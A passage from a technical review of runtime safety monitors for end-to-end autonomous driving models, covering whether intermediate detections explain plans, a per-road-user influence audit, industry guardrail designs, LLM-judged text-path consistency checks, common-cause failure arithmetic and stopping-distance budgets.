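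The passengers had some reason to worry, since a car that confuses pedestrians with cyclists may later forecast their movements wrongly. But their ratings changed with the announcements even though the driving was the same throughout. Omeiza and colleagues suggest that details about such errors are more useful to developers and remote operators than to passengers.

None of these studies tests whether the intermediate outputs help engineers or crash investigators diagnose faults. A researcher could test this by introducing known faults in a simulator, such as deleting one detection or reversing one forecast. One group of engineers would get the video and the planned path, and another would also get the detections and forecasts. Comparing the share of faults each group identified correctly would show how much the outputs help.

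### Planners that never receive the boxes

The third diagnosis in the cyclist example, that the planner ignored a correct forecast, applies only if the planner received the forecast. In PARA-Drive, Weng and colleagues' end-to-end model, the planner doesn't receive it. One network turns the camera images into a bird's-eye-view grid of features. Four parts then work from this grid in parallel: mapping, tracking with motion forecasting, occupancy prediction and planning. The planner receives the grid, a navigation command and optionally data on the car's own motion, but nothing from the other three parts.

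Weng and colleagues point out that a vehicle can turn these parts off or run them less often while driving, using them only for safety checks or a display. With all three off, PARA-Drive runs 2.77 times as fast as UniAD. The plan is the same whether they are on or off, so a box on the screen cannot have influenced it and is not faithful in the causal sense, even if it is perfectly accurate.

The detections are still indirectly connected to the plan, because training the other parts shapes the grid that the planner uses. Weng and colleagues measured this in an open-loop test by leaving out one task at a time during training. Leaving out motion forecasting raised the share of plans that collided from 0.20% to 0.60% and the share that left the road from 0.32% to 4.05%. Leaving out occupancy prediction had almost the same effect. Leaving out mapping did not increase collisions, but the share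 of plans that strayed from the correct lane rose from 1.20% to 3.03%.

An accurate box is therefore a sign that the grid contains useful information about an object. The planner may have used that information too, or it may have extracted something different from the grid, or nothing about that object.

A designer could make the plan depend on the boxes by giving the planner no other information about the scene. Weng and colleagues tested something close to this in a modified UniAD whose planner no longer received the grid. With only a navigation command, 5.88% of its plans collided. Adding the decoded boxes from the forecasting stage lowered this to 0.97%, while adding that stage's hidden features instead lowered it to 0.14%. The boxes leave out information that helps the planner, so in this test the design whose boxes better explain the plan had more collisions.

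VAD's planner receives hidden features for each possible road user, including candidates with low confidence. In *Bench2Drive-Plan*, filtering out candidates and map elements that scored below 0.5 raised the driving score from 47.48 to 50.53. A display with the same cut-off would have hidden these candidates, although they were apparently affecting the driving.

Explaining the plan in words does not solve this problem. *Hint-AD* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes text that merely justifies the car's behaviour from text tied to the driving model's intermediate outputs. Tying the text to the detections can keep it from mentioning a cyclist the model did not detect, but it does not show that the planner reacted to a detected cyclist.

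### Plans that follow the car's own speed

A planner may receive the right features but make little use of them. Li tested a version of VAD whose planner also received the car's own motion, and altered one input at a time. The detection score in the table runs from 0 to 100 and combines several measures of how well the model finds objects.

| Change to the input | Detection score | Average plan error | Plans with a collision |
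|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 0.37 m | 0.33% |
| Blank camera images | 0.0 | 0.46 m | 0.54% |
| Speed halved | 45.5 | 3.19 m | 1.71% |
| Speed set to zero | 45.5 | 6.16 m | 7.98% |

With blank images, VAD detected nothing, yet its plans were on average only 9 cm further from the human driver's path than with normal images. When VAD received normal images but half the car's true speed, its error was more than eight times as large as with the correct speed. A small network that received only the car's motion and the navigation command had an average error of 0.35 m, slightly lower than VAD's.

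One reason is that the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of nuScenes, where continuing at the same speed is usually close to what the human did. The recorded speed also comes from a human driver who could see the road. If that driver had already begun to brake for a cyclist, the car's deceleration would signal a problem even to a model without cameras.

A display of the detections and the plan is misleading on such a test, because on many straight roads the plan would have been nearly the same without any detections. With the cameras working, the screen would show a car ahead and a plan that keeps a sensible distance from it, and a viewer would probably conclude that the model was responding to the car.

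This finding is limited because the test was open-loop and used the variant of VAD that receives the car's motion, not the main one. Blank images still raised the collision rate by about two thirds. Perception matters more in harder situations. Weng and colleagues compared models on 686 nuScenes frames with turns and lane changes. A model that used only the car's own motion had collisions in 0.94% of its plans, compared with 0.05% for PARA-Drive when it received both images and the car's motion.

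*CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible shortcut other than speed. If most of the braking cars in the training data are at junctions, a planner may learn to slow down at junctions instead of responding to braking cars. It would then slow down needlessly at an empty junction and react too late to a car that brakes elsewhere. At a busy junction, the display would look right whether the planner had learned this shortcut or was responding to the braking car, because in both cases the car would slow down while the screen showed another car braking. To tell the two apart, an engineer has to change the scene and check whether the plan changes.

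### Removing one road user at a time

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, present a method for checking this without retraining the planner. They applied it to SparseDrive, whose planner receives features for the 50 detections with the highest confidence. The audit stores the detector's results, replaces the features of one road user with zeros and runs only the planner again. The influence of road user $i$ is the distance between the two plans:

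$$r_i=\lVert f(Q,e)-f_{\setminus i}(Q,e)\rVert_2$$

Here $Q$ is the full set of features, $e$ is the state of the ego vehicle, and $f_{\setminus i}$ is the plan without road user $i$. For SparseDrive, Guo and colleagues report this distance relative to the size of the plan.

A large influence is not a fault in itself, because removing a car directly ahead ought to change the plan. The audit therefore compares influence with physical relevance, a score for whether the road user could affect the ego vehicle:

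$$\rho_i=c_i\cdot\max(\pi_i,\tau_i)\cdot\omega_i$$

The detection confidence is $c_i$. The path term $\pi_i$ measures how much the road user, or its short-term movement at its current speed, overlaps the corridor the ego vehicle will drive through. The urgency term $\tau_i$ rises as the time-to-collision falls. The weight $\omega_i$ depends on the type of road user and is higher for pedestrians. For a van with a confidence of 0.9, a path term of 0.8, an urgency of 0.5 and a class weight of 1, the relevance is 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72. A parked car well to the side has path and urgency terms of zero, so its relevance is zero.

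Guo and colleagues call a road user relevant if this score is at least 0.6 and irrelevant if it is below 0.2. To find suspicious cases, they divide each influence by the largest one in the frame to get $\tilde I_i$, and calculate

$$\text{PCR}_i=\tilde I_i\,(1-\rho_i)$$

The audit flags a road user if this score exceeds 0.5 and the road user's relevance is below 0.6. The full formula also has a factor for how much the influence varies between environments, which the audit cannot measure from single frames.

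### What the audit found

Recorded driving has no labels for the objects that should have influenced a plan, so Guo and colleagues first tested the audit on 400 artificial scenes with a simple planner they had programmed to make specific mistakes. It braked for real hazards, but also for mailboxes in all weather and for billboards in sunshine. The audit found 89% of these false dependencies, and 95% of its flags were correct. Flagging every object with a large influence found 92%, but only 34% of those flags were correct, because the cars and pedestrians the planner was right to react to also had a large influence. In one scene, three objects beside the road made the planner cover only 23.0 m. With the flagged objects removed, it covered 35.9 m.

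This test shows that the method can find mistakes of this type when the planner reacts to them strongly. The F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.61 with a version of the planner that depended only weakly on the false cues.

The audit of SparseDrive covered 4,016 detections in 81 frames from nuScenes. Removing a relevant road user changed the plan by 4.6% on average, and removing an irrelevant one changed it by 0.5%, so relevant road users had about 9.5 times as much influence. But the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame changed the plan by 4.8% on average, about as much as a typical relevant one.

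That last comparison may make SparseDrive look worse than it is, because it compares a maximum with an average. Each frame contains dozens of irrelevant road users, and the largest of dozens of small, noisy effects will be well above their average. The comparison still shows that, in some frames, SparseDrive's plan depends noticeably on a road user that the relevance score classifies as irrelevant.

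The ratio of 9.5 may in turn make SparseDrive look better than it is, because it compares the effect of one relevant road user with that of one irrelevant one, and irrelevant ones are far more common. In a related measurement, Guo and colleagues counted 64 relevant road users and more than 3,000 irrelevant ones. Removing all the irrelevant ones at once changed the plan by about 0.11. If this figure is on the same scale as the others, it is more than twice the effect of removing one relevant road user.

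The audit can also remove the flagged road users while the car drives. On SparseDrive, removing them raised the average plan error from 0.89 to 0.96 m and the collision rate from 0% to 0.08%. Guo and colleagues conclude that open-loop scores are barely sensitive to whether a planner depends on the right objects, which agrees with Li's findings. Their own stability index improved from 0.887 to 0.896. But on real frames, the index uses the same relevance score that decides which road users the audit removes, so they describe it as an upper bound. None of these figures shows that the changed plans would be safer.

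The evidence is also limited to an open-loop test of one planner, SparseDrive, on 81 frames (about 40 seconds of driving). Guo and colleagues reset the planner's memory before every frame, so the results may differ in normal operation.

### Where the audit can go wrong

The relevance score uses SparseDrive's own boxes, speeds, classes and confidences. Guo and colleagues call it an external anchor because it does not use statistics from the training data, but it still depends on the model's perception. If the model misses a bus, there are no features to remove, so the audit cannot measure whether the bus affected the plan. If the model detects a phantom car straight ahead with high confidence, the audit rates the car as relevant and never flags it, even when the planner brakes for it.

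A weak detection of a real hazard can cause the opposite error. Suppose a pedestrian stands directly in the car's path in poor light, and the model detects them with a confidence of only 0.3. With a path term of 1 and a class weight of 1.2, the relevance is 0.3 × 1 × 1.2 = 0.36. If the planner brakes for this pedestrian more than for anything else in the frame, the suspicion score is 1 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.64, so the audit flags a correct reaction. If the system removed flagged features while driving, it would delete the pedestrian from the planner's input.

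Physical relevance also leaves out some things a careful driver considers. A child standing still on the kerb is outside the car's corridor and has no time-to-collision, so the child's relevance is zero. Slowing down for the child is sensible, but the audit would count this as a false dependency. Some of the irrelevant road users that influenced SparseDrive may be cases like this.

Removing a road user's features can also give a misleading measure of its influence on the plan. If two pedestrians are crossing side by side, removing either one may leave the plan unchanged because the other is enough to make the car stop, so both would seem to have no influence. Replacing the features with zeros may also give the planner an input unlike anything it received in training, so the plan could change because the input is unfamiliar and not because the road user is gone. The test also removes everything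 about a road user at once, so it cannot show whether the planner used the position, speed or forecast.

### True of the road or true of the planner

Intermediate outputs must describe the road accurately to be useful for a hazard alarm, but to explain a plan they must reflect what caused it. A single scene can show how different these requirements are.

Suppose the ego vehicle suddenly slows from 10 m/s to 5 m/s. The screen shows a cyclist ahead and a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. The cyclist is real and its box is in the right place, but the pedestrian is a figure on a poster. An engineer reruns the planner on the same moment, first without the cyclist's features and then without the pedestrian's. The planner still slows to 5 m/s in the first run but continues at 10 m/s in the second.

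The cyclist's box is accurate but did not cause the braking. A monitor can still use it to detect a collision course if the plan leads into the cyclist a second later. The pedestrian's box is a false detection, so a monitor that relied on it could raise a false alarm, but it correctly explains why the car slowed down.

Confusing the two can lead to the wrong repair. The removal test reveals a false detection and a planner that did not react to the cyclist at all and might have kept going on a street without the poster. An investigator who saw only the screen would probably miss both faults and conclude that the car had braked for the cyclist and that the planner handles cyclists well.

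A safety monitor that checks the plan against the detected boxes can work better when the planner doesn't depend on those boxes. If the planner receives only the boxes, their errors affect both the plan and the monitor. If the planner works separately from the boxes, as in PARA-Drive, an error in decoding a box need not cause a matching error in the plan, so the monitor is more likely to detect a conflict. However, both the planner and the monitor still miss an object that is absent from the shared grid.

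Removing features, as CADET does, only works if the planner receives separate features for each road user, which PARA-Drive's planner does not. An investigator can instead remove the road user from the camera images. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe an example where deleting a pedestrian from the scene changes a driving model's decision from "stop" to "go". This method works for any planner that uses cameras, even if the model never detected the road user. However, the investigator must realistically edit the images from every camera that shows the road user, across several frames if the planner has a memory. The method is therefore better suited to investigating a recorded incident than to checking the planner while the car is driving.

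## How do developers of road vehicles use these outputs?

Several developers describe vehicles in which a separate layer checks the paths that a learned planner proposes. General Motors and Waymo both decode objects partly for this check. The developers mostly publish their designs and intentions, and the accounts from General Motors, Waymo and PlusAI don't include rates of missed hazards or false alarms for the check itself.

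### Checks that use the driving model's outputs

*Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes the design at General Motors. Shared encoders turn the sensor data into hidden features, and perception decoders turn these features into a map and tracks of other road users. The trajectory generator receives both the hidden features and the decoded outputs. Guardrails can use the same map and tracks to keep the trajectory within physical limits, drivable space and safety margins.

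Such a guardrail could keep the car from hitting a van that the decoders have detected, but not one they have missed. Agarwal does not explain whether the guardrail corrects a trajectory that fails its check, picks another or brakes.

General Motors also uses the perception outputs in training, to penalise collisions and departures from the road. Like VAD's collision loss, this probably reduces the number of conflicts for the guardrails to detect. Agarwal expects the decoded outputs to make faults easier to trace and safety easier to validate, but reports no tests of this. The company intends to base all its products, from driver assistance to driverless cars, on this one system.

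Waymo's robotaxis have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data into hidden features and structured outputs, such as objects and road layout. The company says it has the structured outputs partly so that it can validate safety during driving. The model's decoder predicts what other road users will do, generates trajectories and outputs signals for validating them. A separate onboard layer then verifies the trajectories.

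Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an "independent" AI-based layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws. The layer acts as a "hard backstop" when a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo does not specify what the backstop makes the vehicle do, or which system's perception the layer uses. The driving model outputs signals for validation, so the layer probably relies at least partly on that model, and "independent" may mean separate software rather than separate perception.

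Waymo reports that its vehicles have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, based on more than 100 million miles. That figure reflects the sensors, maps, planner and validation layer together, so it does not show how many crashes the validation layer prevented.

### Checks with their own view of the road

NVIDIA runs a safety-certified perception and planning stack alongside an end-to-end stack that uses Alpamayo, its own driving model. In June 2026, NVIDIA described a layer of rule-based guardrails with their own perception and automatic emergency braking. In that description, NVIDIA did not specify which sensors the guardrails share with the end-to-end model, or how the vehicle chooses when the two disagree. The arrangement is the reverse of Kaljavesi and colleagues' experiment, in which an end-to-end model checked a modular system.

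*NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework* (Topan, Anand and colleagues) gives example targets that suggest how reliable a runtime safety check has to be. One target allows a single needless activation of the emergency brake at high speed in 10,000 hours, and another allows one camera error in detecting obstacles relevant to lane changes in the same time. These targets illustrate what a developer might have to prove. RiskMonitor, set to catch half of UniAD's unsafe plans, would raise more than 100 separate false alarms an hour in recorded street traffic, or over a million in 10,000 hours.

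In Mobileye's design, a Primary system proposes a trajectory, a Guardian checks whether it is safe and feasible, and a Fallback takes over if the trajectory fails the check. In Mobileye's example of deciding whether to brake, the camera is the Primary, the radar is the Guardian and the LiDAR is the Fallback. The outcome is the same as a majority vote among the three.

The combination goes wrong only if at least two systems fail. If the Primary is wrong, either the Guardian must wrongly accept its proposal or the Fallback must be wrong too. If the Primary is right, the Guardian must wrongly reject it and the Fallback must then fail. With a failure probability $\epsilon$ for each system, and independent failures, the combined probability is

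$$3\epsilon^2(1-\epsilon)+\epsilon^3=3\epsilon^2-2\epsilon^3$$

Slides from Mobileye express this as an error on the order of $\epsilon^2$. If each system fails in one of 1,000 situations, the combination fails in about three of a million. But if a tenth of each system's failures have a common cause, such as a type of obstacle missing from all the training data, the combination fails in at least 100 of a million situations, more than 30 times as many. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how independent the three systems are.

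Mobileye uses separate components for sensing, planning and acting, so its Guardian is not a direct example of a monitor for end-to-end models like UniAD.

PlusAI's *Our Software Architecture* describes a self-driving truck in which a guardrail layer follows an end-to-end model that produces perception outputs and motion forecasts. The diagram lists the sensors as an input to the guardrails, which suggests that the guardrails do not depend only on the model's detections. A second computer monitors the health of the main one and is designed to bring the truck safely to a stop after a fault.

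The second computer has its own cameras but shares its radar with the main system. A health check covers faults such as a computer that stops responding, but it would not necessarily react to a working computer that plans to drive into a car it has failed to detect. PlusAI's trucks carry paid freight in Texas with a safety driver on board, but the company gives no results for either protection.

### Wayve's objection to a second system

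Wayve, a London company that supplies end-to-end driving software to carmakers, is sceptical of combining a rule-based stack with a learned one. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, chief executive Alex Kendall argues that the combination can have the weaknesses of both, or just add cost and complexity. He still wants an architecture that supports a safety case, but he wants it to remain end-to-end and learned from data.

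In a July 2026 Reuters article, Shirouzu reports that Wayve's driving model produces a "safety map" of the surrounding traffic and identifies safe paths. Wayve's engineers argue that hand-written safety rules fail in unusual situations because nobody can write rules for all of them in advance. That is a fair objection to fixed rules, but if the safety map and the plan come from the same features, the same error, such as a failure to detect a cyclist, can affect both. Shirouzu does not describe what happens if a plan conflicts with the map.

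Nissan plans to use Wayve's software in a van by March 2028. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, calls it the "most advanced" but finds it hard to see how the software makes decisions.

According to Shirouzu, Tesla also uses an end-to-end model, and its cars use cameras as their only sensors. Any obstacle check in a Tesla therefore has to use the same camera images as the driving model, even if a separate network does the checking.

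### Autoware's planned interface

Autoware is an open-source driving system. Its *Autonomous driving stack architecture* sets out a plan for moving from hand-written modules to learned ones and marks what version 2.0.0 already contains.

Autoware's first step replaces only the planner with a learned one. Version 2.0.0 includes such a planner, which receives tracked objects, traffic-light states and a map, and proposes several trajectories. In the second step, which version 2.0.0 does not implement, perception is learned as well. Engineers could train the whole chain end to end, but an interface would remain between perception and planning, and perception would have to deliver what the planner requires. Autoware's developers expect this design to make testing and debugging easier.

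If the interface carries only decoded objects, an engineer can see all the information the planner receives about other traffic. But a planner limited to decoded boxes can have more collisions, as Weng and colleagues found with a modified UniAD.

In Autoware's third step, a single network turns sensor data into a trajectory without separately detecting lanes or traffic lights, so it outputs no bounding boxes for a monitor to use. The fourth step adds a separate safety perception system, which can use LiDAR and radar. A "safety guardian" compares that system's detections with the learned model's predictions. This could catch an obstacle that the cameras miss in fog.

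The guardian is also still only planned. The closest existing software is a set of filters that reject trajectories if they exceed the vehicle's limits, cross certain map boundaries or break traffic-light and crosswalk rules. Autoware has published the filters, but version 2.0.0 does not launch them.

### Models that write out their reasoning

Researchers can already connect Autoware to Alpamayo 1.5, an open NVIDIA model with 10 billion parameters. It is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which combines image understanding with a language model and outputs driving actions. Alpamayo 1.5 takes camera images and the car's recent motion, and produces a path for the next 6.4 seconds and a short text that gives a manoeuvre and a reason for it, such as slowing down because the traffic light is red.

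The model outputs no boxes or motion forecasts, so a vehicle that needs an overlap check has to get the positions of other road users from another source. NVIDIA's second driving stack could supply them.

Waymo uses a language model alongside its object detection. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on a road where the lanes are still clear. An overlap check would find no conflict with a path past the fire, but the language model can prompt the car to take another route. Waymo considers such models too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness to work alone. Mobileye restricts its slow reasoning system to decisions that do not affect safety.

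### Checking the path against the text

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) test whether the text can be used to check the path. If the text describes a stop but the path only slows the vehicle down, one of the two is probably wrong. They collected 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator that reconstructs real drives, and labelled them by hand.

They first checked whether each text was reliable, meaning that the scene supported its claims, the manoeuvre was safe and the reason fitted the manoeuvre. Of the 150 texts, 100 met all three conditions. Of the 50 that failed, 43 made claims that the scene did not support. In one, the model wrote that it was keeping its distance from a vehicle ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. Of the 75 texts about keeping the lane, 61 were reliable, compared with 16 of the 42 about changing lanes.

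Yu and colleagues tested three monitors on the 100 pairs with reliable text. In 26 of these pairs, the path did not match the manoeuvre stated in the text. The simplest monitor converts the text and the path into labels from a fixed list and checks whether they match. The other two give the text and the path's waypoints to a second AI model, the judge, which scores their agreement from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

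Waypoints alone can mislead the judge on a bend. In one case, Alpamayo's text output described a move to the left to avoid a rubbish bin, but its path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading because the road curved right. Relative to the lane centre, the car moved from 0.96 m on the right to 0.54 m on the left, which matched the text. The best monitor therefore also takes the lanes from a detailed map, finds the route that the path follows most closely, and gives the judge the distance from the lane centre at each waypoint.

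The table shows results for two of the four judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and Jev 1.14. Jev 1.14 is a model that picks an answer without generating text. The last two columns show how well the same alarms match a separate label for whether the path itself would create a hazard. The headway rule doesn't use the text and raises an alarm if any road user is within the area the car could reach in two seconds.

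| Monitor | Mismatches found (of 26) | Alarms on matching pairs (of 74) | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | Alarms on safe paths (of 91) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels | 9 | 13 | 2 | 20 |
| Waypoints, Opus | 18 | 15 | 5 | 28 |
| Waypoints and lanes, Opus | 21 | 4 | 7 | 18 |
| Waypoints and lanes, Jev | 23 | 22 | 7 | 38 |
| Two-second headway | – | – | 4 | 33 |

Of the 26 paths that did not match the text, 27% were unsafe, compared with 3% of the paths that matched. But many mismatches were harmless, so only 7 of the best monitor's 25 alarms were for unsafe paths.

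Yu and colleagues describe the headway rule as a simple reference point. They did not test a check of the planned path against the positions or forecasts of other road users, so the results do not show that reading the text works better than reading boxes. The sample is also small, and one person labelled most of it.

Speed is another obstacle. Alpamayo produces a plan every 0.1 seconds. Jev took about that long to reach a verdict, but it raised alarms on 30% of the matching pairs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a more selective judge, took 3.75 seconds. A car at 10 m/s travels 37.5 m in that time. Yu and colleagues did not time Opus. Requiring two alarms in a row raised the precision of a small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, from 58% to 88%, but lowered its recall from 88% to 60%.

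### When text and path are wrong together

Suppose the model fails to detect a stopped bus, outputs text stating that it will keep its lane because the road is clear, and plans a path straight ahead. The text and the path match, so the monitor raises no alarm. The same common-cause failure occurs when a monitor checks the path against the model's list of detections and the bus is missing from that list.

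Two of the nine unsafe paths in the test matched their text, as did five of another 15 that Yu and colleagues collected from especially hazardous scenes. A consistency monitor would have passed all seven of these unsafe paths, even if it made no errors.

The monitor also needs reliable text, which people selected in this study. The 50 pairs they left out contained eight more unsafe paths. In one of these pairs, the text proposed moving left to overtake while a car was coming the other way. A path that followed this text would pass the check and could cause a head-on crash, while a path that stayed safely in its lane would raise an alarm.

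A match does not prove that the reasoning caused the path, either. Yu and colleagues cite *VLADriveBench*, which found that the reasoning text influences the actions of Alpamayo 1.5 but not those of another model, ORION.

Yu and colleagues propose screening the text for reliability during driving and giving the judge information about other road users. The judge currently receives only the car's own motion, so it cannot check a promise to keep a distance. With detections from a separate perception system, a monitor could test whether the vehicle named in the text is ahead and whether the planned path keeps clear of it. It could also find the stopped bus that the text omits, if the perception system detects it.

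## What can such a monitor contribute to a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. A monitor that reads the driving model's own detections can support the part of the argument about planning errors, but not the part about objects the model fails to detect. Its logs can also provide evidence about how the vehicle performs in service and help investigators diagnose faults. Both uses require less of the monitor than a claim that it prevents crashes would.

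### A small safety argument

A safety case starts with a top claim and breaks it down until evidence can support each part. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* offers reusable patterns for such arguments. For a driverless taxi that runs a model like UniAD, the top claim might be that the taxi is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver on city streets in daylight. The table lists the claims needed to support it.

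| Claim | Evidence it needs | Does it depend on the driving model's own perception? |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely proposes an unsafe plan | Closed-loop tests and supervised road driving, scored against the true positions of other road users | Yes |
| The monitor catches a stated share of the unsafe plans | The share caught among all unsafe plans, including those caused by missed objects | Yes, for every box, speed and forecast |
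| The alarm comes early enough | Timings on the vehicle's own computer, and the distances at which the model first detects objects | Partly |
| The fallback avoids the crash without causing another | Closed-loop tests with traffic behind the taxi that reacts to it | No for braking in a straight line, yes if the fallback steers around objects the model detects |
| Needless interventions are rare | Long stretches of ordinary driving | Yes, because phantom objects cause them |
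| The taxi stops safely if the monitor itself stops working | Tests in which engineers switch the monitor off during a drive | No |

Most of these claims would depend less on the driving model if the monitor perceived the road independently. *Assuring the Safety of End-to-End Learning-Based Autonomous Driving through Runtime Monitoring* (Zhang, Grieser and colleagues, 2020) describes an early system of this kind, a model vehicle whose network turned LiDAR data directly into steering and drive commands. If a monitor detected that the vehicle was violating a predefined safety rule, it selected a strategy to bring the vehicle into a safe state. The network output no bounding boxes, so errors in them could not affect the monitor.

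### What shared misses do to the numbers

Suppose a fleet's driving model produces 1,000 unsafe plans in a year, each of which would cause a crash without intervention. A monitor that misses 10% of them would leave 100. A 10% miss rate is optimistic but not absurd, since Argus missed about 5% of violations in simulation, though it used a separate perception model.

Now suppose that 400 of the 1,000 unsafe plans come from objects that the planner and the monitor both miss. The monitor catches none of these, and it still misses 10% of the other 600. In general, if $s$ is the share of unsafe plans with a shared cause and $q$ is the miss rate for the rest, the overall miss rate is

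$$m=s+(1-s)\,q=0.4+0.6\times0.1=0.46$$

The monitor leaves 460 unsafe plans, so it only roughly halves their number. The table shows the result for other values of $s$, with $q$ fixed at 10%.

| Share of unsafe plans with a shared cause | Overall miss rate | Reduction in unsafe plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10-fold |
| 5% | 14.5% | 6.9-fold |
| 20% | 28% | 3.6-fold |
| 40% | 46% | 2.2-fold |
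| 80% | 82% | 1.2-fold |

Improving the monitor's rules helps little when many of the failures are shared. Even if $q$ were zero, the 400 shared failures would remain, and the reduction would be 2.5-fold. Suppose the developer instead adds a radar that detects three quarters of the objects the cameras miss. The monitor can then check 300 of the 400 plans it previously could not, and at a 10% miss rate it lets 30 of them through. Adding the 100 it still cannot check and the 60 it already missed gives 190 failures, a reduction of more than fivefold.

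The 40% is an assumption, because Xiong and colleagues did not count the shared failures. A precise estimate would also require many cases. If 20 of 50 collisions had a shared cause, the 95% confidence interval for the share would run from about 28% to 54%, corresponding to a 2.9-fold to 1.7-fold reduction. The share probably also depends on conditions. A model that misses few vehicles in sunshine may miss many in fog, where the monitor would then help least.

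A developer who tests the monitor on the wrong cases can overlook the shared part entirely. Testing only conflicts with road users that the model detected gives the 10% figure. If the test set instead includes every plan that conflicts with a road user's true position, it gives the 46% figure directly, though only for the mix of weather and roads in the test.

The fallback adds further losses. Let $u$ be the number of unsafe plans, $f$ the chance that the fallback fails to prevent a crash after a correct alarm, $a$ the number of needless interventions and $h$ the chance that one of them causes a crash. The number of crashes is then

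$$u\,\big[m+(1-m)f\big]+a\,h$$

Suppose that $f$ is 5% and that the fleet makes 10,000 needless stops, 1% of which end with another car hitting the taxi from behind. The total is then 460 + 27 + 100 = 587 crashes, only a 1.7-fold reduction. Without shared failures it would be 100 + 45 + 100 = 245, a fourfold reduction, so the tenfold figure overstates the benefit even for a fully independent monitor.

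### Published models of common-cause failure

*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) presents a common-cause model of four complete system designs for driverless motorway driving. The first has three full driving channels that vote. In the second, a checker compares each planned trajectory with its own model of the surroundings, and a fallback can take over. The third stacks two pairs of driver and checker. The fourth, AD-EYE, has a second channel that uses simplified perception to set limits for the first, and a separate fallback.

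Drago and colleagues assume that each complex component, such as a planner or a checker, fails once in 100,000 hours on average. In the standard setting, 12.5% of this failure rate comes from events that can disable two or more components at once. A failed component produces wrong output in 30% of cases and no output in the rest. If no part of the system can select an action, the vehicle carries out a stored stopping manoeuvre, which succeeds 85% of the time.

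The design with two stacked pairs was the safest over the first 35,000 hours. In the long run, AD-EYE was the most likely to end in a safe stop rather than an unsafe state. Changing the share of failures with a common cause barely affected how often each design ended safely. A larger share increased the average time until a system stopped working, because a single shared event replaces several separate ones. With three components that each fail at rate $\lambda$ and an independent share $p$, the total rate of failure events is roughly $3\lambda p+\lambda(1-p)$. This gives 2.9 events per 100,000 hours when 95% of failures are independent, and 2.6 when 80% are.

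We can't infer from Drago and colleagues' model that shared failures hardly matter for a monitor that reads UniAD's boxes. In the model, components fail at a constant hourly rate, and most then stop producing output, which the rest of the system can detect. When UniAD misses a bus, no component has broken down. The planner proposes a path, the monitor approves it, and both would do the same in the next similar scene. The checkers in the model also have their own perception or their own picture of the surroundings, and the model assumes a common-cause share of at most 20%. Its failure rates are preliminary estimates because no reference data exist.

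The model is more useful for the last claim in the safety argument. In the single-checker design, the vehicle halts if the checker stops sending output. A monitor for UniAD should work the same way, because otherwise the vehicle couldn't distinguish a crashed monitor from a clear road. Whether the stopping manoeuvre succeeds also matters most in the designs that use it most often. When Drago and colleagues varied the manoeuvre's success rate between 75% and 95%, the long-run outcome changed more for AD-EYE and the single-checker design than for the others.

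### Detection, decision and braking

A correct alarm is useless if the vehicle can no longer act on it. Sharifi (2024), in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, notes that a monitor has to predict a violation early enough for a correction to work, and has to do so on the vehicle's limited computing hardware. For a stationary obstacle, the distance the vehicle needs at speed $v$ and braking rate $a$ is

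$$d=v\,(t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{brake}})+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

In the worst case, the obstacle comes into view just after the model has taken in a set of images. The next set is taken in one frame later, and the result takes another frame, for a total delay of 1.11 seconds with UniAD and 0.12 seconds with the reduced version of VAD. The table gives the distance needed to stop, assuming that the monitor needs 0.01 seconds, the brakes take 0.2 seconds to build up force, and the car then brakes at 6 m/s².

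| Speed | UniAD, one warning | UniAD, three warnings in a row | Reduced VAD, one warning | Reduced VAD, three warnings in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 21.5 m | 32.7 m | 11.6 m | 12.8 m |
| 20 m/s | 59.8 m | 82.0 m | 39.9 m | 42.3 m |

UniAD's grid extends about 51 m ahead of the car and VAD's about 30 m, so at 20 m/s neither model can detect a stationary obstacle early enough to be sure of stopping, however good the monitor is. The length of the plan also limits the monitor. At 10 m/s, a three-second plan covers 30 m, and an overlap check can't react to anything beyond that. If the monitor uses UniAD and waits for three warnings, the car needs 32.7 m to stop, so it may still hit the obstacle. To claim credit for this monitor, a developer would have to restrict the taxi to lower speeds, accept more false alarms or use faster hardware.

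The vehicle has to start braking on its own and involve a person afterwards, because waiting for a human to take over would use up most or all of the warning time. Atakishiyev and colleagues note that a takeover usually lasts a few seconds.

Average warning times are also weak evidence. FusionMonitor's highway alarms came an average of 2.31 seconds before the collision. A car at 20 m/s needs about 1.87 seconds of warning to stop for a stationary obstacle (0.2 seconds for the braking force to build up and 1.67 for the braking itself), so the average leaves about 0.44 seconds to spare. But some of those alarms came later than average, and the average leaves out the collisions the monitor never detected. The safety argument needs the share of all dangerous situations in which the alarm came early enough, with a separate figure for wet roads, where braking takes longer.

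### What the standards require

ISO 26262, published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed processor or a software bug. It ranks risks in four levels, from ASIL A (the lowest) to ASIL D. A safety mechanism must detect a fault and bring the vehicle into a safe state before the fault can cause an accident, so it needs a time budget like the one above.

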